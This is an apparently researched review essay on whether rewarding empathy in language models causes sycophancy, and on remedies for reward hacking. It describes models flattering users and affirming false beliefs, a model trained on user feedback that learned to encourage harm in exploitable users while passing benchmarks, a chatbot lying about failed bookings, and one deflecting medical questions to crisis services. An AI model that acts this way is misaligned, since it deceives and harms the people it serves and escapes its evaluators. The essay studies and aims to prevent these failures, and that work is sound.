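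*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (2026) grades replies by how far they validate the user's perspective, and treats validation as a problem only when it is excessive. This is reasonable, but a single scale has no obvious place for a reply that fully accepts the user's hurt and firmly questions their belief, which is often the best reply.

### Training models to sound warm

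Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) found that models trained to be warmer made more mistakes (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, *Nature*). They used GPT-4o to rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies from 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style. They then trained five models, ranging from an 8-billion-parameter Llama to GPT-4o itself, to imitate the rewrites, using supervised fine-tuning rather than reinforcement learning. The study therefore bears on empathy scores only indirectly, since an empathy reward might make replies warmer in a different way.

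The preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025) includes the rewriting instructions given to GPT-4o, which were to validate the user's feelings and keep every factual detail unchanged.

Ibrahim and colleagues then asked the original and warm models questions with known answers about general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine. Some versions of each question included a remark about the user's mood or their relationship with the chatbot. Others included a false belief, such as "I think the answer is London" after a question about the capital of France. The analysis covers 439,792 observations.

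| What the message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the chatbot | 5.2 |
| The question and an emotion | 8.9 |
| The question and sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

On plain questions, the error rate rose most for medicine (8.6 points) and least for general knowledge (4.9 points). The increases of 10 to 30 points given in the abstract are well above these averages.

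Warm models were about 40 per cent more likely than the original models to affirm a false belief. In the paper's example, a user who feels down about everything thinks the Earth is flat. The original model replies that the Earth is a sphere, while the warm model expresses sympathy and agrees that it is flat.

To check whether any fine-tuning would have reduced accuracy as much, the team trained three of the models on cold versions of the same conversations, with direct, concise and unemotional replies. The cold models' error rates were consistently lower than the warm models', and ranged from 3 points above the originals' to 13 points below them. The warm models also wrote shorter replies, but this doesn't explain the gap, because their error rate was still 7.0 points higher after an adjustment for length.

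Most of this would not have shown up on standard tests. The warm models did about as well as the originals on benchmarks of mathematics and broad knowledge, except that the small Llama lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test. They also refused harmful requests about as often. RLVER's nearly unchanged mathematics score is therefore weak evidence that its replies are accurate when a user is upset and mistaken.

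### Whether warmth was to blame

*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* disputes this explanation. Its team built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source. They also trained control models on the replies in their original tone, which the *Nature* study did not do. The table shows how many percentage points each model lost on three factual tests after training on the original replies and after training on the warm ones.

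| Test | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 9 / 9 | 9 / 6 | 3 / 2 |
| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 2 / 6 | 5 / 9 | 14 / 5 |
| Medicine (MedQA) | 2 / 3 | 3 / 4 | 10 / 9 |

The average loss was 6.3 points with the original replies and 5.9 with the warm ones, so warmth made no difference overall. The team attributes the loss to the mismatch between long, mixed conversations and short factual tests.

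This seems to contradict the result from the cold-trained controls, but differences between the two studies could explain it. The newer study used only small models and about ten times as many conversations. Its neutral models were trained on old ChatGPT replies, whereas the cold models were trained on newly rewritten ones. Two of its three factual tests were multiple choice, which gives a warm model less room to soften an answer than the free text that Ibrahim and colleagues graded.

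The control provides even weaker evidence about agreement with false beliefs. On the sycophancy test in this study, Llama gave the sycophantic answer about 96 per cent of the time before any training, and the other two models did so nearly as often. Training on warm replies could hardly have raised these rates, so the test provides no evidence against the finding of 40 per cent more agreement.

The effect of a user's distress is less settled. The same team put sad, angry, happy or desperate remarks around factual questions and gave them to six models, four of which had further training on replies in a chosen tone. The remarks made every model more honest on a test of whether it contradicts its own stated beliefs under pressure, and slightly less sycophantic. Medical reasoning got worse in five of the six. The accuracy of the Llama model without the further training fell from 43 to 29 per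 cent, partly because it sometimes referred people to crisis services instead of answering their question.

Both studies fine-tuned models to sound warm, which is not quite the same as empathy, since a reply can sound like a friend's without showing much understanding. Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth by comparing how likely a text is after words like "My friend said" with how likely it is after words like "The stranger said". When the other team tested this measure on pairs of replies, it matched people's judgement of which was more empathetic only 31 per cent of the time, against 78 per cent for GPT-4o. People did, however, rate the retrained models' replies as warmer.

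### People like being told they are right

Researchers can check the answer to a factual question, but a reply about the wedding message is harder to check because nobody outside the family knows what the sister intended. Cheng and colleagues dealt with this by comparing chatbots with people. They gave 11 leading models thousands of requests for advice and descriptions of harmful actions, and measured how often a reply explicitly approved of what the user had done or planned to do. The models approved 49 per cent more often than people did.

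Two thousand of the requests came from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. In all of these cases, the community had decided that they were, but the models still approved of the person's actions in 51 per cent of them. Fortune (2026) gives the example of a post about leaving litter in a park without bins. One person replied in a popular answer that the park expects visitors to take their rubbish home. According to The Decoder, GPT-4o praised the poster's intentions.

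The team then tested how such approval affects people in three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of their behaviour. Those who got approval felt 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The effects were larger when participants imagined themselves in someone else's conflict. When people wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after disapproval, compared with 50 per cent after approval.

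Yet participants rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality. They also trusted the approving chatbot more and were 13 per cent more likely to say they would come back to it.

One of the experiments also varied the tone, with warm and neutral versions of both the approving and the disapproving replies. Tone had no significant effect on how right people felt they were or how willing they were to make amends. The harm came from the approval, which suggests that a chatbot could be warm with the hurt sibling without making the quarrel worse.

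The experiments had no condition in which the chatbot acknowledged the person's feelings without commenting on their behaviour. Cheng and colleagues found that people often took neutral replies as approval. If this is common, "You must feel so let down" on its own may sound to the hurt sibling like agreement that the wedding plan is fine. EPITOME gives that sentence full marks for interpretation and adds nothing for mentioning the sister's side. In the experiments, the approving replies mentioned the other person's perspective significantly less often.

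### User approval as a reward

These ratings would be dangerous to use as a reward. In the live chats, approval added 0.46 points on a seven-point quality scale. Suppose a developer used that rating as the reward, with a KL penalty coefficient of 0.2, and the starting model was equally likely to approve or disapprove. The best policy would then approve 91 per cent of the time. If the developer first rescaled the ratings to run from 0 to 1, the figure would be 59 per cent. Even a small preference for approval therefore shifts the policy, and the size of the shift depends heavily on choices that look purely technical, such as rescaling the ratings.

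The user also gives the rating straight after the conversation. The harm comes later, if the siblings stop speaking, and it partly affects a sister who never used the chatbot.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users, over several rounds with new conversations each time. In the therapy conversations, users described a temptation, such as drug use, and gave a thumbs-up when the model supported it. The model gave safe advice at first, but within a few rounds it was encouraging violence, theft and substance abuse.

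The team then made only 2 per cent of users exploitable in this way and gave the model background notes that hinted at which users these were, for example by describing someone as gullible. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. Its scores on standard sycophancy and toxicity tests did not change, because such tests contain few of the cues that triggered the behaviour.

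A simulated user's reactions depend on a persona that the policy can partly infer from the conversation, so RLVER's policy has an incentive to learn which people want to hear that they are blameless. A classifier such as EPITOME's does not reward this kind of targeting, because it applies the same standards to every user.

Attempts to prevent the manipulation had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety training data, even as three-quarters of the total, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the model's benchmark scores. Using a second language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data worked better in the therapy setting. In the travel-booking setting, the same filter stopped the chatbot from lying about failed bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk people out of booking instead.

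Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward bad behaviour, and say the feedback does not represent real users in general. The models are also old and small by today's standards, though larger ones, up to 27 billion parameters, also behaved badly. In more recent work, Pulipaka and colleagues cite two 2026 studies in which even carefully filtered training data produced sycophancy, and they write that no training-stage fix has yet been established.

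A milder version of the problem reached users on 24 and 25 April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

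Before the release, automated tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI did not test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update because of the positive signals from users. It changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday, 27 April, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

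OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment. It published no experiment that removed only the thumbs-up reward from the update, so how much user ratings contributed to the sycophancy is unknown. The update also changed how ChatGPT used its memory of past conversations, which OpenAI says can make sycophancy worse in some cases. Still, this is the only case here in which a company trained a widely used chatbot partly on user approval, and the reward and the tests with users both failed because they relied on what people liked.

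### The argument that rewarding empathy breeds sycophancy

The argument has four premises:

1. An empathy reward is higher when a reply leaves the person feeling better or more understood.
2. People often feel that way when a reply endorses their belief or approves their action.
3. Nothing else in the reward cancels this gain when the belief is false or the action harmful.
4. The policy already writes some replies of this kind, so training can make them more common.

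If all four are true, training will make the policy more sycophantic. The last is the easiest to accept, because the 11 models often sided with people whom a forum had judged to be wrong.

The first premise fits scores based on a simulated user's mood or direct user ratings very well, but it doesn't fit EPITOME, which grades what a reply expresses rather than how the person receives it. A classifier reward could still produce sycophancy if agreement happened to occur alongside the phrases it scores highly, but the argument gives no reason to expect that.

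The evidence for the second premise is good but incomplete. Cheng and colleagues compared approval with disapproval and asked about quality and trust, but not about whether people felt more understood. Somebody might feel better understood by a reply that took their hurt seriously and then asked what the sister had said about it.

The main objection is that good empathy includes honest disagreement. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a user whose peers have just humiliated them for believing that the Earth is flat. Agreeing would be sycophantic, and a lecture on physics would ignore the humiliation. A good reply would be clear that the Earth is round and kind about what happened. On this view, a reward that produces sycophancy is a bad measure of empathy and should be replaced with a better one.

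This view of empathy seems right, and the experiment on tone supports it, but it is less helpful to a developer who has to choose a reward. Some of RLVER's simulated people want criticism, so its reward sometimes favours disagreement. But this happens only when the script specifies that the person wants criticism, and the people who most need to hear that they are wrong often don't want to.

Another objection is that the link between warmth and agreement is specific to some models and the data they were trained on. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) tested 13 open-weight models playing more and less agreeable personalities. The agreeable personality made some models clearly more sycophantic, but it made no difference to others or made them less sycophantic. So warmth doesn't have to lead to agreement. However, the link was among the strongest in Qwen 2.5 7B, the family and size of model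 that RLVER started from.

### Training for warmth without losing accuracy

The team that blamed the training data also tried to improve it. They collected 4,803 examples that resembled the tests more closely, and had GPT-4o write two sets of replies to the same messages. Every reply in the first set was warm. The second set, which they call adaptive, was direct for mathematics, logic and law, professional for medicine and safety, firm when a user pressed for agreement, and warm for emotional support.

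| Test | Model | Before | All warm | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty under pressure | Llama | 50% | 27% | 42% |
| | Qwen | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| | DeepSeek | 68% | 55% | 62% |
| Resisted sycophancy | Llama | 3.7% | 3.7% | 9.6% |
| | Qwen | 6.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% |
| | DeepSeek | 4.3% | 5.6% | 5.6% |
| Counselling replies (out of 5) | Llama | 3.47 | 3.61 | 3.57 |
| | Qwen | 3.95 | 3.56 | 3.69 |
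| | DeepSeek | 3.55 | 3.64 | 3.58 |

Most of the losses on factual tests disappeared with this data, which supports the claim that the mismatch had caused them. But the all-warm models became less honest under pressure in all three families, and each was less honest than its adaptive counterpart, which was trained on replies to the same messages. This is evidence against warmth, although the paper was written partly to defend it. It shows that applying warmth to everything reduced honesty in this experiment, not that warmth always has to.

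Adaptive tone was the better compromise for honesty, but it reduced sycophancy only slightly in absolute terms. Even the best model was still sycophantic more than 90 per cent of the time. Counselling scores barely improved for two of the models and fell for the third. The method also assigns tone by subject, so it does not work well when a frightened person asks a medical question and needs both warmth and precision.

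All of this was supervised training. The most direct evidence on the question comes from the same team's single run of reinforcement learning on an empathy reward. Besides its small losses in factual knowledge and honesty, the model became slightly less resistant to sycophancy. One run of one small model can't establish a trend, but the change is in the direction the argument predicts.

Instructions alone don't solve the problem either. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on general knowledge fell from 73 to 62 per cent when it was told to be warm throughout, but not when it was told to be warm about emotional matters and direct about facts. Under every prompt, however, it remained sycophantic at least 89 per cent of the time. Pulipaka and colleagues tested eight widely used models in longer conversations and found that they tended to give in to sustained pressure. When told to put accuracy first, the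 models became cold and dismissive.

Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding warmth and accuracy together, or training on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies. A joint reward is fairly easy to build for questions with an answer key. For the hurt sibling, it would have to give a higher score to a reply for saying that nobody in the conversation knows why the sister stayed away.

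## Limiting the gaming and testing for it

A developer who rewards warmth and accuracy together still has to test whether this worked. Circular evaluation, which uses the same scorer to train the model and to measure the result, can't show whether it did, because any flaw in the scorer that the policy exploited also raises the measured score. The table shows how much five of the systems rely on circular evaluation.

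| System | Training reward | Main evaluator | Check of empathy independent of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| PARTNER | EPITOME's classifiers | The same classifiers | Choices by six psychology students; word overlap with expert rewritings |
| EmpRL | Three classifiers trained on EPITOME's labels | The same classifiers | Ratings by three graduate students, but none of the model before reinforcement learning |
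| RLVER | Mood of a user played by DeepSeek-V3 | The same simulator with new scenarios | Other teams' retests with different judges |
| Echo-N1 | Judges trained with replies that Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote and graded | Gemini 2.5 Pro | None that leaves Gemini out |
| PERM | Grades from GPT-4o-mini | The language model that judges EQ-Bench3 | Choices by 68 readers |

Suppose a score $S$ is the real quality of a reply, $Q$, plus an error, $E$. Training then changes the average score by

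$$\Delta S = \Delta Q + \Delta E$$

If the score rises by 2 points, the developer can't tell whether quality rose by 2 or the error did. New conversations with the same scorer don't help. A second scorer on the same scale, with its own error $E'$, gives

$$\Delta S - \Delta S' = \Delta E - \Delta E'$$

If the first score rises by 2 points and the second by only 0.5, the first scorer's error has grown by 1.5 points more than the second's. The remaining 0.5 could be a real gain or an error both scorers share.

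RLVER's model has been checked this way on EQ-Bench3, which was not used in its training. It scored 61.8, compared with 60.1 for the untrained model, but when Wang and colleagues ran the untrained model eight times, its best run scored 61.6. RLVER's gain is therefore hardly larger than the ordinary variation between runs. This gives little support to the 66-point gain on the simulator, though it doesn't prove that the policy gamed the simulator, because EQ-Bench3 uses different tasks.

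Echo-N1 did better on a partial check. Zhang and colleagues scored its 30 test conversations once with Gemini alone, which was also one of the chatbots under test, and once with a panel of GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, DeepSeek R1 and Gemini. With Gemini as the only judge, training raised the original Qwen model's score from 14.8 to 72.6, closing 76 per cent of the gap to Gemini's 90.7. With the panel, the score rose from 52.0 to 75.0, closing about 60 per cent of the gap to Gemini's 90.0. The two scores cover different qualities, so the comparison is rough, but the gain doesn't seem to depend on having Gemini as the only judge.

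PERM has the most useful check of the five because people compared the model's replies from before and after training, although the replies were not about those people's own problems.

### Stopping early or capping the drift

The simplest remedy is to train less. A developer can stop early, or set a maximum for the KL divergence from the starting model.

Changing the scale of the score changes the best policy under the usual KL penalty, but not under a cap. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing β by ten, so a penalty that was strong for scores from 0 to 6 becomes weak for scores from 0 to 60.

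Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025) tested the KL penalty on general dialogue in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They trained four models of 7 or 8 billion parameters with PPO and used GPT-4 to compare each model's replies with the starting model's throughout training. With an ordinary reward model and no penalty, the win rate dropped sharply late in training. The KL penalty largely prevented the drop but also limited the gains.

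The penalty applies to individual words, so it discourages harmless rewording along with gaming. For example, "This must be terrifying" and "How frightening for you" mean nearly the same, but a policy that switches from one to the other is penalised for the change.

Empathy researchers have used KL penalties too. EmpRL's penalty kept its replies fluent, but nobody tested whether it also limited gaming.

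To stop training early, the developer needs a second measure, since the training score may keep rising after quality has peaked. Reporting the result then requires a third measure, because choosing the best of many noisy scores on the second inflates that score. For example, the untrained model's best run on EQ-Bench3 was 1.5 points above its reported score.

### Several reward models and a cautious estimate

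An ensemble is a group of reward models that score the same reply. If their scores differ, at least one must be wrong, so a developer can treat the difference as a warning.

Suppose three reward models all give "This must be terrifying" a score of 2, and give a string of sympathetic phrases 6, 5 and 1. There are three common ways to combine the scores:

| Method | "This must be terrifying" | String of phrases |
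|---|---|---|
| Average | 2 | 4 |
| Lowest score | 2 | 1 |
| Average minus half the variance | 2 | 1.7 |

The string of phrases scores higher than the better reply under the average, but lower under the two cautious methods. Miao et al. credit Coste et al. and Eisenstein et al. with showing that ensembles reduce reward hacking.

Scoring cautiously with several reward models only helps if they make different mistakes. The reward model that ruined one of Echo-N1's runs was trained on pairs in which the better reply was usually longer. Ten copies trained on the same pairs would probably all have favoured long replies, so their agreement would have been falsely reassuring. For empathy, it would make more sense to combine different kinds of scorer, such as a classifier, a simulated user and a judge, after putting their scores on a common scale. These scorers could still all overrate a phrase like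 "I'm so sorry".

None of the five systems was trained on an ensemble of this kind. PERM's harmonic mean is similarly conservative because it gives low grades more weight, but GPT-4o-mini gives all the grades, so one grading error can raise several at once.

### Accuracy as a constraint

Most rewards with several parts add them up with fixed weights, so a large enough gain in one part can outweigh a loss in another. In the example of the person whose sister missed their birthday, suppose "She obviously meant it" scores 0.9 for the user's mood and 0 for accuracy, while asking about the sister's reasons scores 0.3 for mood and 1 for accuracy. If mood has a weight of 1 and accuracy has a weight of 0.5, the totals are 0.9 and 0.8, and training favours the unsupported claim.

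A constraint sets a minimum instead:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[r_{\text{emp}}] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[a] \ge 0.95$$

A common way to train with such a limit is to use the reward $r_{\text{emp}} + \lambda(a - 0.95)$, where $r_{\text{emp}}$ is the empathy reward and $a$ is 1 for an accurate reply and 0 for an inaccurate one, and to adjust the weight $\lambda$ during training. The weight rises while average accuracy is below 95 per cent and falls while it is above, but never goes below zero. In the example, $\lambda$ would have to pass 0.6 before the honest reply received a higher reward. If the policy then learned flattery that scored 1.0 for mood, $\lambda$ would have to pass 0.7. A developer who fixes the weight before training can't know either threshold.

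An average can still hide serious failures. Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate the 2 per cent of simulated users who were exploitable, and a limit that allowed 5 per cent of replies to be bad would permit all of this manipulation. The developer would need to apply the limit separately to vulnerable users, or give no reward to any reply that fails the check. In RLVER, Wang and colleagues already give no reward when the model's thoughts are not inside the required tags, which a program can check. But no program can check what the sister intended.

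Relevance would be a useful second constraint, because a policy can pass an accuracy check by saying very little. For example, "You must feel so let down" makes no false claim about the sister, but it could be said to thousands of other people.

None of the five systems treats accuracy or relevance this way, so the case for doing so in empathy training rests on argument rather than results. PERM's bystander grade comes closest, but it enters the reward as a weighted term. Wang and colleagues tried three weights:

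| Weight of the bystander grade | EQ-Bench3 total | Warmth (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 66.2 | 13.0 |
| 0.5 | 66.6 | 12.7 |
| 1.0 | 66.4 | 12.5 |

They report fawning when the weight is low, and cautious replies and slower gains in empathy when it is too high. Yet the totals differ by only 0.4 points, so a developer who looked only at the benchmark would hardly notice the fawning. A developer who uses a constraint still has to choose a number, and a limit that is too strict could also hold back empathy. But "no more than 5 per cent false claims" is probably easier to defend than a weight of 0.5.

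### Filtering the reward model with InfoRM

The remedies so far leave the individual reward model as it is. Miao and colleagues changed it. Their reward model, InfoRM, uses an information bottleneck, which compresses each reply so that only details that help to predict people's preferences are worth keeping. It works in four steps:

1. A language model processes the message and the reply, and describes them with a list of numbers. Each number has a mean, $\mu$, and a spread, $\sigma$.
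2. InfoRM draws a random value for each number, $s = \mu + \sigma\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is noise. A large spread blurs the number.
3. A small network turns these values into a reward.
4. Training makes the recorded preferences more probable, as for any Bradley–Terry reward model, but charges for information.

The quantity that training raises is

$$\log P(y^+ \text{ chosen}) - \beta\,(D^+ + D^-)$$

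where $D^+$ and $D^-$ measure how far the descriptions of the better and worse replies are from a default bell curve centred on zero. This $\beta$ sets the price of information and has nothing to do with drift from the starting model. If the default has a spread of 1, a number with a mean of 0 and a spread of 1 costs nothing and carries no information. A number with a mean of 2 and a spread of 0.5 costs

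$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(2^2 + 0.5^2 - 1 - \ln 0.5^2\right) \approx 2.3$$

before multiplying by $\beta$. It is worth keeping only if it improves the predictions by more than its price. A quirk that appears in a few training pairs usually won't be.

The compressed descriptions also help during reinforcement learning. Miao and colleagues record them for the starting model's replies, then deduct a penalty when a new reply lies far from the centre. They use the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far away a reply is relative to the normal variation in that direction. If the starting model's replies have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, a new reply 2 units from the centre has a distance of 1 in the first direction and 4 in the second. If the descriptions follow a bell curve in these two directions, 61 per cent of ordinary replies have a distance greater than 1, but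 only about 0.03 per cent have a distance greater than 4.

Unlike a KL penalty, this penalty doesn't lower a reply's score merely for new wording. It can also help warn of reward hacking. Miao and colleagues count a reply as an outlier if under 1 per cent of ordinary replies would be as far out. In training with an ordinary reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first, then rose sharply as replies began to show signs of reward hacking. Miao and colleagues suggest using that rise to decide when to stop training.

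The table shows how often GPT-4 preferred replies from InfoRM with the distance penalty to those from each alternative, all trained from Qwen2.5-7B. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Alternative | Helpfulness prompts: won / lost | Harmlessness prompts: won / lost |
|---|---|---|
| One ordinary reward model | 74% / 10% | 77% / 4% |
| One ordinary reward model, KL penalty | 65% / 11% | 34% / 27% |
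| Ensemble, average | 38% / 20% | 54% / 15% |
| Ensemble, lowest score | 50% / 16% | 58% / 13% |
| Ensemble, average less uncertainty | 49% / 17% | 58% / 13% |
| InfoRM without a penalty | 32% / 28% | 35% / 20% |
| InfoRM, KL penalty | 51% / 17% | 32% / 28% |

InfoRM with its penalty won every comparison. On helpfulness, its closest rival was an average of several ordinary reward models, which came fairly close. On harmlessness, where reward hacking was more common, one ordinary reward model with a KL penalty came much closer than any ensemble. Without any penalty, InfoRM lost to that combination on harmlessness by 38 per cent to 30.

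The cautious ensembles did no better than the plain average here. Judging by how each method did against InfoRM, averaging also did better than taking the lowest score with Mistral, slightly worse with Llama 2, and about the same with Llama 3.

A developer could not have predicted these differences from the reward models' accuracy. On new pairs from the helpfulness data, InfoRM was right 74.4 per cent of the time and the ordinary reward model 74.7 per cent. On RewardBench, which tests the models on unfamiliar pairs, the figures were 78.5 and 77.3 per cent respectively.

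All of this evidence comes from general dialogue and a summarisation task, and GPT-4 judged both which replies won and which were hacked. Its instructions for spotting hacking covered excessive caution, replies that miss the point, and wordy or repetitive text. Sympathy that misreads a person doesn't clearly fit any of these.

InfoRM may also work less well for empathy. Its bottleneck removes details that don't help to predict the preferences in the training data, but reply length did help in Echo-N1's data, so InfoRM would probably have kept it. It would probably also keep "I'm so sorry" if people usually preferred the replies that contained it.

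The distance penalty, which penalises departures from the starting model's typical replies, might miss a policy that sends everybody the same stock consolation, because such an ordinary reply might not be an outlier. It might also penalise good replies, which could be outliers if the starting model is bad at empathy. Wang and colleagues report that RLVER's model began well below zero and finished at about +4 on a scale from −5 for solving problems to +5 for empathy. The penalty might have limited that change, whether it was real or gamed.

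### A test that could tell the difference

No remedy is reliable by itself, so a developer needs a test that the policy can't pass by exploiting flaws in its reward. Each part of the test below would catch a different kind of failure.

| Part of the test | Result that would count as gaming |
|---|---|
| A scorer and a simulator not used in training | Their scores fall while the training score rises |
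| Blind ratings by the people addressed | The training score rises, but people feel no better understood |
| Expert review | Misreadings or harmful advice become more common among high-scoring replies |
| Diversity and length | The gain disappears among replies of equal length, or comes from sentences that would suit anybody |
| False-belief questions from upset users | Agreement with false beliefs grows, especially when users are upset, and agreeing replies score higher |
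| Outcomes after the conversation | People rate the conversation higher but are no better off a week later, or are worse off |

The developer should run every part of the test on the model before reinforcement learning, on versions saved at several stages of training, and on a control model trained for the same length of time with a general-purpose reward. The control matters because a general-purpose reward may improve replies as much as an empathy reward does, as seems to have happened with PERM on EmpatheticDialogues.

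**The new scorer and simulator** should come from different model families than the training reward. Zhang and colleagues criticise SAGE for using one model both to play the person and to score the conversation. In their own simulator, the model that plays the person doesn't know the scoring criteria, and a separate judge has to list evidence of progress and harm before it gives a score. The test should copy that separation and use a judge that had no part in training. Conversations should also start with no earlier messages, because they found that models could pick up the right style from a human-written history. A smaller gain on the new scorer doesn't prove gaming, since some of any gain is usually due to luck or familiarity with the old scorer. A fall in the score is much harder to explain without gaming.

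Participants should describe a real trouble of their own and talk to one version of the model, chosen at random, without knowing which. They should all receive the same information about talking to a chatbot, because beliefs about the writer affect how empathic a reply seems. They should rate how understood they felt separately from how much they liked the conversation, since people also like being told they are right. The sample has to be large enough that a meaningful improvement in how understood people feel is unlikely to be missed. Halving the margins of error in PERM's study would take about 270 people instead of 68, and comparing separate groups of people, as this test would, takes more.

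Experts should practise together before they rate anything, because three of them read the question on interpretations so differently. They should review a random sample of replies and also the highest-scoring ones, where a flaw in the scorer will show up most often.

**For diversity**, counting repeated phrases is a start, but a policy can reword a generic reply endlessly. A better check is to pair each reply with a different distressed person's message and have an independent judge score it again. The score for "I'm so sorry, that sounds really hard" would barely drop, while the score for a reply about the coming anxiety attack should drop a lot. If training raises the original score without making this drop larger, the policy has probably learned to comfort people in general. Zhang and colleagues used a similar swap to make training examples for their judge of human-likeness. EPITOME's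 classifier would be no use here because its scores barely depend on the message.

**The false-belief questions** need calm and upset versions of the same message. Suppose the untrained model agrees with a false belief 10 per cent of the time when the user is calm and 15 per cent when the user is upset, and training raises these rates to 12 and 30 per cent. Agreement rose by 2 points for calm users and 15 for upset ones, so 13 points of the increase for upset users are specific to distress. Some upset users should be right about the facts, because otherwise a model could pass by contradicting everyone.

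**Later outcomes** are the hardest to measure. A developer could ask people after a week how they are feeling, whether the problem has improved and whether they have talked to anybody else about it. In the case of the hurt sibling, the developer could ask whether the two are speaking. Return visits are a poor measure, because people may come back to a chatbot that helped them or to one that flattered them. People in crisis should not take part in a randomised comparison with a weaker model, so the test would provide the least evidence about those for whom a bad reply matters most.

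All this would cost far more than the training. Wang and colleagues trained each of their models in under six hours on four graphics processors, with less than $30 of calls to GPT models. A small team could run the automatic tests first, drop any version that fails, and spend its money on asking people about the versions that pass.
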